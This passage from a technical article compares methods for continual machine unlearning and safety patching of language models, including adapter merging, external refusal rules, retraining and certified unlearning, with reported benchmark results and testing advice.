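Another way to remove the effect of order is to train each patch separately on the original model and then combine the patches. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this for models that read images as well as text in *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning*. They train a separate LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, for each unlearning request, and merge all the adapters again each time they add one.

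Adding up the adapters would already make order irrelevant, but overlapping patches can then cancel or reinforce one another. Each adapter's change to a weight matrix is a sum of simple pieces $\sigma uv^{\top}$, where $v$ is the input direction that a piece responds to, $u$ is the output direction it changes, and $\sigma$ is its strength. Two pieces partly cancel if $(u_1\cdot u_2)(v_1\cdot v_2)$ is negative. The merging method, called MCU, tries to reduce this in four steps:

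1. Express all the adapters in shared coordinates and keep the six strongest pieces of each.
2. Shrink any row of the resulting matrices that is unusually large, so that a few coordinates don't dominate the merge.
3. Adjust the directions as little as possible so that pieces from different requests no longer oppose one another.
4. Add up the adjusted adapters and convert the total back into one change to the model.

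After 50 requests on Qwen2-VL-7B, these steps clearly worked better than plain addition. Accuracy was 31.4% rather than 47.9% on questions about the forgotten documents, where lower is better, and 85.4% rather than 80.7% on retained documents.

The researchers merged the same 50 adapters in their original order, in reverse and in one random order, and every reported score was the same for all three. Because the method treats the adapters as an unordered collection, this result was almost certain. It confirms that the software works as intended but isn't independent evidence about how patches interact. The test also reused the finished adapters, and retraining them with new random seeds could change the merged model.

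MCU is commutative, but it doesn't guarantee batch equivalence, because the merged model may differ from one trained to forget everything at once. It doesn't guarantee preservation of earlier forgetting either, because each new adapter changes the merge. Over 100 requests, with checkpoints every ten requests, accuracy on previously forgotten material rose by an average of 1.1 points between checkpoints, compared with 5.5 points for MMUnlearner, which updates the model sequentially.

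MCU also did less damage than MMUnlearner over these 100 requests. Accuracy on retained documents fell from 88.1% to 75.6% with MCU and to 42.7% with MMUnlearner. On a general test of questions about images, MCU's merged model scored 76.8%, the same as before unlearning, while MMUnlearner's model scored 48.0%. These results come from a benchmark of invented medical reports and labour contracts, and Wang and colleagues didn't test a text-only model.

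The company has to keep every adapter for as long as it expects new requests. Each takes up about 92 MiB, so 100 need 9 GiB, compared with 15.5 GiB for the full model. Merging 100 adapters took about four minutes on an ordinary processor. Training takes far longer, because each request needs three passes over the data and each pass takes roughly five minutes on a GPU.

Even with separate adapters, the company can only partly withdraw a patch by leaving its adapter out. The researchers merged 19 of 20 adapters and tested the model on the material that the missing one was meant to remove. Accuracy was on average only 12.6 points higher than when that adapter was used alone, because the other adapters also suppressed some of the same material.

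### Keeping the rules outside the model

Pan and Wang built ICCU to keep refusal rules outside the model. The system sorts the examples in each forget set into groups of similar content, and a language model writes one rule per group. ICCU stores each rule with the group's average *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents meaning, and can then discard the examples. When a user asks a question, the system compares the question's embedding with the stored averages. If none is close, the model answers normally. Otherwise, a language model checks whether the question matches any of the three nearest rules.

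The system stores the same rules whatever order they are added in, and it retrieves them by similarity, not by date. Every rule leads to a refusal, so no two rules can conflict. The distance that counts as "close" doesn't depend on order either, because it is the largest of the thresholds calculated for the separate requests.

Pan and Wang require continual unlearning to be order-invariant and derive that property from this design. Their experiments test whether new rules interfere with old ones, which is a different question. In one, they switched on the rules for biology, cybersecurity and chemistry in every combination. Refusal rates on dangerous questions hardly changed, and with all the rules active, the rates stayed above 93% in each field. In another, they sent 20 requests in a fixed order, which produced 400 rules. The refusal rate for each earlier request never varied by more than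 about 2 percentage points, and refusals of harmless questions stayed between 2% and 5%.

The requests can still affect one another a little, though the effects would be the same in any order. Because the system uses the largest threshold for all questions, one request with widely varied examples could send many more harmless questions to the second check. A new rule might also push an older one out of the nearest three.

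The main drawback is that the unwanted knowledge stays in the model. Pan and Wang acknowledge this and describe their method as a way to control behaviour when the model is used. It may suit a company that runs its own chatbot, but anyone who obtained the weights could run the model without the rules.

The checks also take time and can be wrong. Dangerous questions took an average of between 116 and 204 milliseconds to check, compared with 45 for general knowledge questions. On a benchmark about invented authors, the system wrongly refused between 1% and 8% of the English questions it should have answered, but about 30% of the same questions in Chinese. Pan and Wang say this is probably because the embeddings of permitted and forbidden questions overlap more in Chinese.

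### Retraining

The most direct way to handle deletion requests is to train a new model on the remaining data. The order of the requests has no effect because training doesn't use it. This holds if the company also fixes the order of the remaining data and the random seeds, since either can change the result.

Retraining guarantees that the deleted examples have no direct influence on the new model, but the model may still learn the same thing from other text. The company has to keep all its training data and pay for a full training run after each deletion request or group of requests, which Pan and Wang call prohibitively expensive for large language models.

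Retraining only the patches is cheaper. The company keeps the unpatched model and the examples for every patch, and each time it adds a patch, it fine-tunes a fresh copy of that model on all the examples together. The order in which complaints arrived then makes no difference, provided the company shuffles the examples in a way that doesn't depend on when they arrived. The cost of each update grows with the number of patches, but fine-tuning needs far less data than the original training, so this is the version a chatbot company is most likely to be able to afford.

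### Certified unlearning

*Certified unlearning* tries to come provably close to retraining without its full cost. The company adds random noise to the weights before publishing the model, so the result is a probability distribution over models. For any set of possible models $O$, the guarantee is

$$\Pr(\text{unlearned}\in O)\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr(\text{retrained}\in O)+\delta$$

and the same inequality holds with "unlearned" and "retrained" swapped. The retrained model gets the same kind of noise. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, for example, no outcome can be more than about 11% likelier under one procedure than under the other, apart from the small allowance $\delta$.

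*The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (Hu, Duan and Zhang, 2026) extends this guarantee to a model that learns a series of tasks and receives deletion requests along the way. The retrained model used for comparison depends only on which tasks remain. If two orders of the same deletions use the same amount of noise, both results must therefore be close to the same target. Applying the inequality twice shows that they are also close to each other, with $2\varepsilon$ in place of $\varepsilon$ and $(1+e^{\varepsilon})\delta$ in place of $\delta$, so order is nearly irrelevant to the published model.

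Order still affects how much noise the guarantee requires, because the noise has to hide the remaining distance between the unlearned model and the retrained one, and some orders leave a greater distance. In an experiment with 30 image-classification tasks, Hu and colleagues deleted the same tasks in two orders. The final distance was about twice as large when some requests included tasks learned before the previous deletion as when every request covered only tasks learned since then. The older tasks had already influenced later learning and earlier corrections, which made their effects harder to estimate.

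The simplest of their methods relies on the model's tendency to forget old tasks and adds enough noise to hide what is left. The others store the curvature of the loss for each task and use it to estimate how the weights would have differed without the deleted tasks. One version stores detailed curvature information, while another stores only one number per weight.

| Method | Time | Peak memory | Distance from retrained model, before noise |
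|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 951 s | 0.9 GB | 0 |
| Detailed curvature | 269 s | 5.7 GB | 0.0087 |
| One number per weight | 284 s | 1.1 GB | 0.0094 |
| Natural forgetting | 261 s | 1.0 GB | 0.0835 |

With noise added, the curvature methods kept accuracy close to that of retraining. Natural forgetting was much more sensitive to how precisely the researchers could bound the remaining distance.

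These methods are a long way from use on a large language model. The experiment trained only about 420,000 weights, on top of a fixed image network. The proven limit on the harm from noise grows with the square root of the number of weights, so for 8 billion weights it would be about 140 times as large if everything else stayed the same. The proofs also need known limits on the steepness and curvature of the loss, which would be hard to establish for a large network. Unless the company uses a stronger version of the method, the guarantee covers only the noisy published model, and the internal copy used for further training may still contain traces of deleted data.

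### When none of these is practical

If a company has only a patched model, without its original weights or the earlier training examples, it can't remove the effect of order, but it can reduce the risk and look for damage.

Patching related behaviours together is the best place to start. If the dose and doctor complaints are both pending, the engineers can train both patches in one run and check each set of examples against the other rule, so they would notice any doctor example that states a dose. Joint updates may also work better in general, as they did in the image-network tests by Wang, Zhao and colleagues. The engineers should still store the two sets of examples separately so they can later withdraw one rule without losing the other.

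After every new patch, engineers should retest all the earlier ones. This takes 190 tests over a series of 20 patches, but a computer can run most of them. Each test should include indirect questions and role-play as well as plain requests, and the engineers should record the failure rate each time so that they notice a slow rise. If a chatbot passes 100 independent prompts, its true failure rate could still be almost 3%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.5%, the engineers would need about 600 prompts without a failure. They should also test abilities that no patch was meant to change, such as first-aid advice.

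If an earlier patch has weakened, mixing some of its examples into the next round of training (replay) may restore it, as it did for safety training. Engineers then have to check that the chatbot hasn't started refusing harmless requests.

Trying several orders is worthwhile when only a few patches are waiting and the company has the computing power for the extra runs. Three patches have six possible orders, so testing each with three random seeds takes 18 runs. With more patches, the engineers can sample orders at random. Ten random orders have a 65% chance of including one from the best tenth, and 22 have a 90% chance. If that is still too many runs, they could vary only the last two or three patches, since the latest requests affected the result most in tests by Wang, Zhao and colleagues. They should choose the order with one set of test prompts and measure its performance with another,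 because the best score out of many runs is partly luck.
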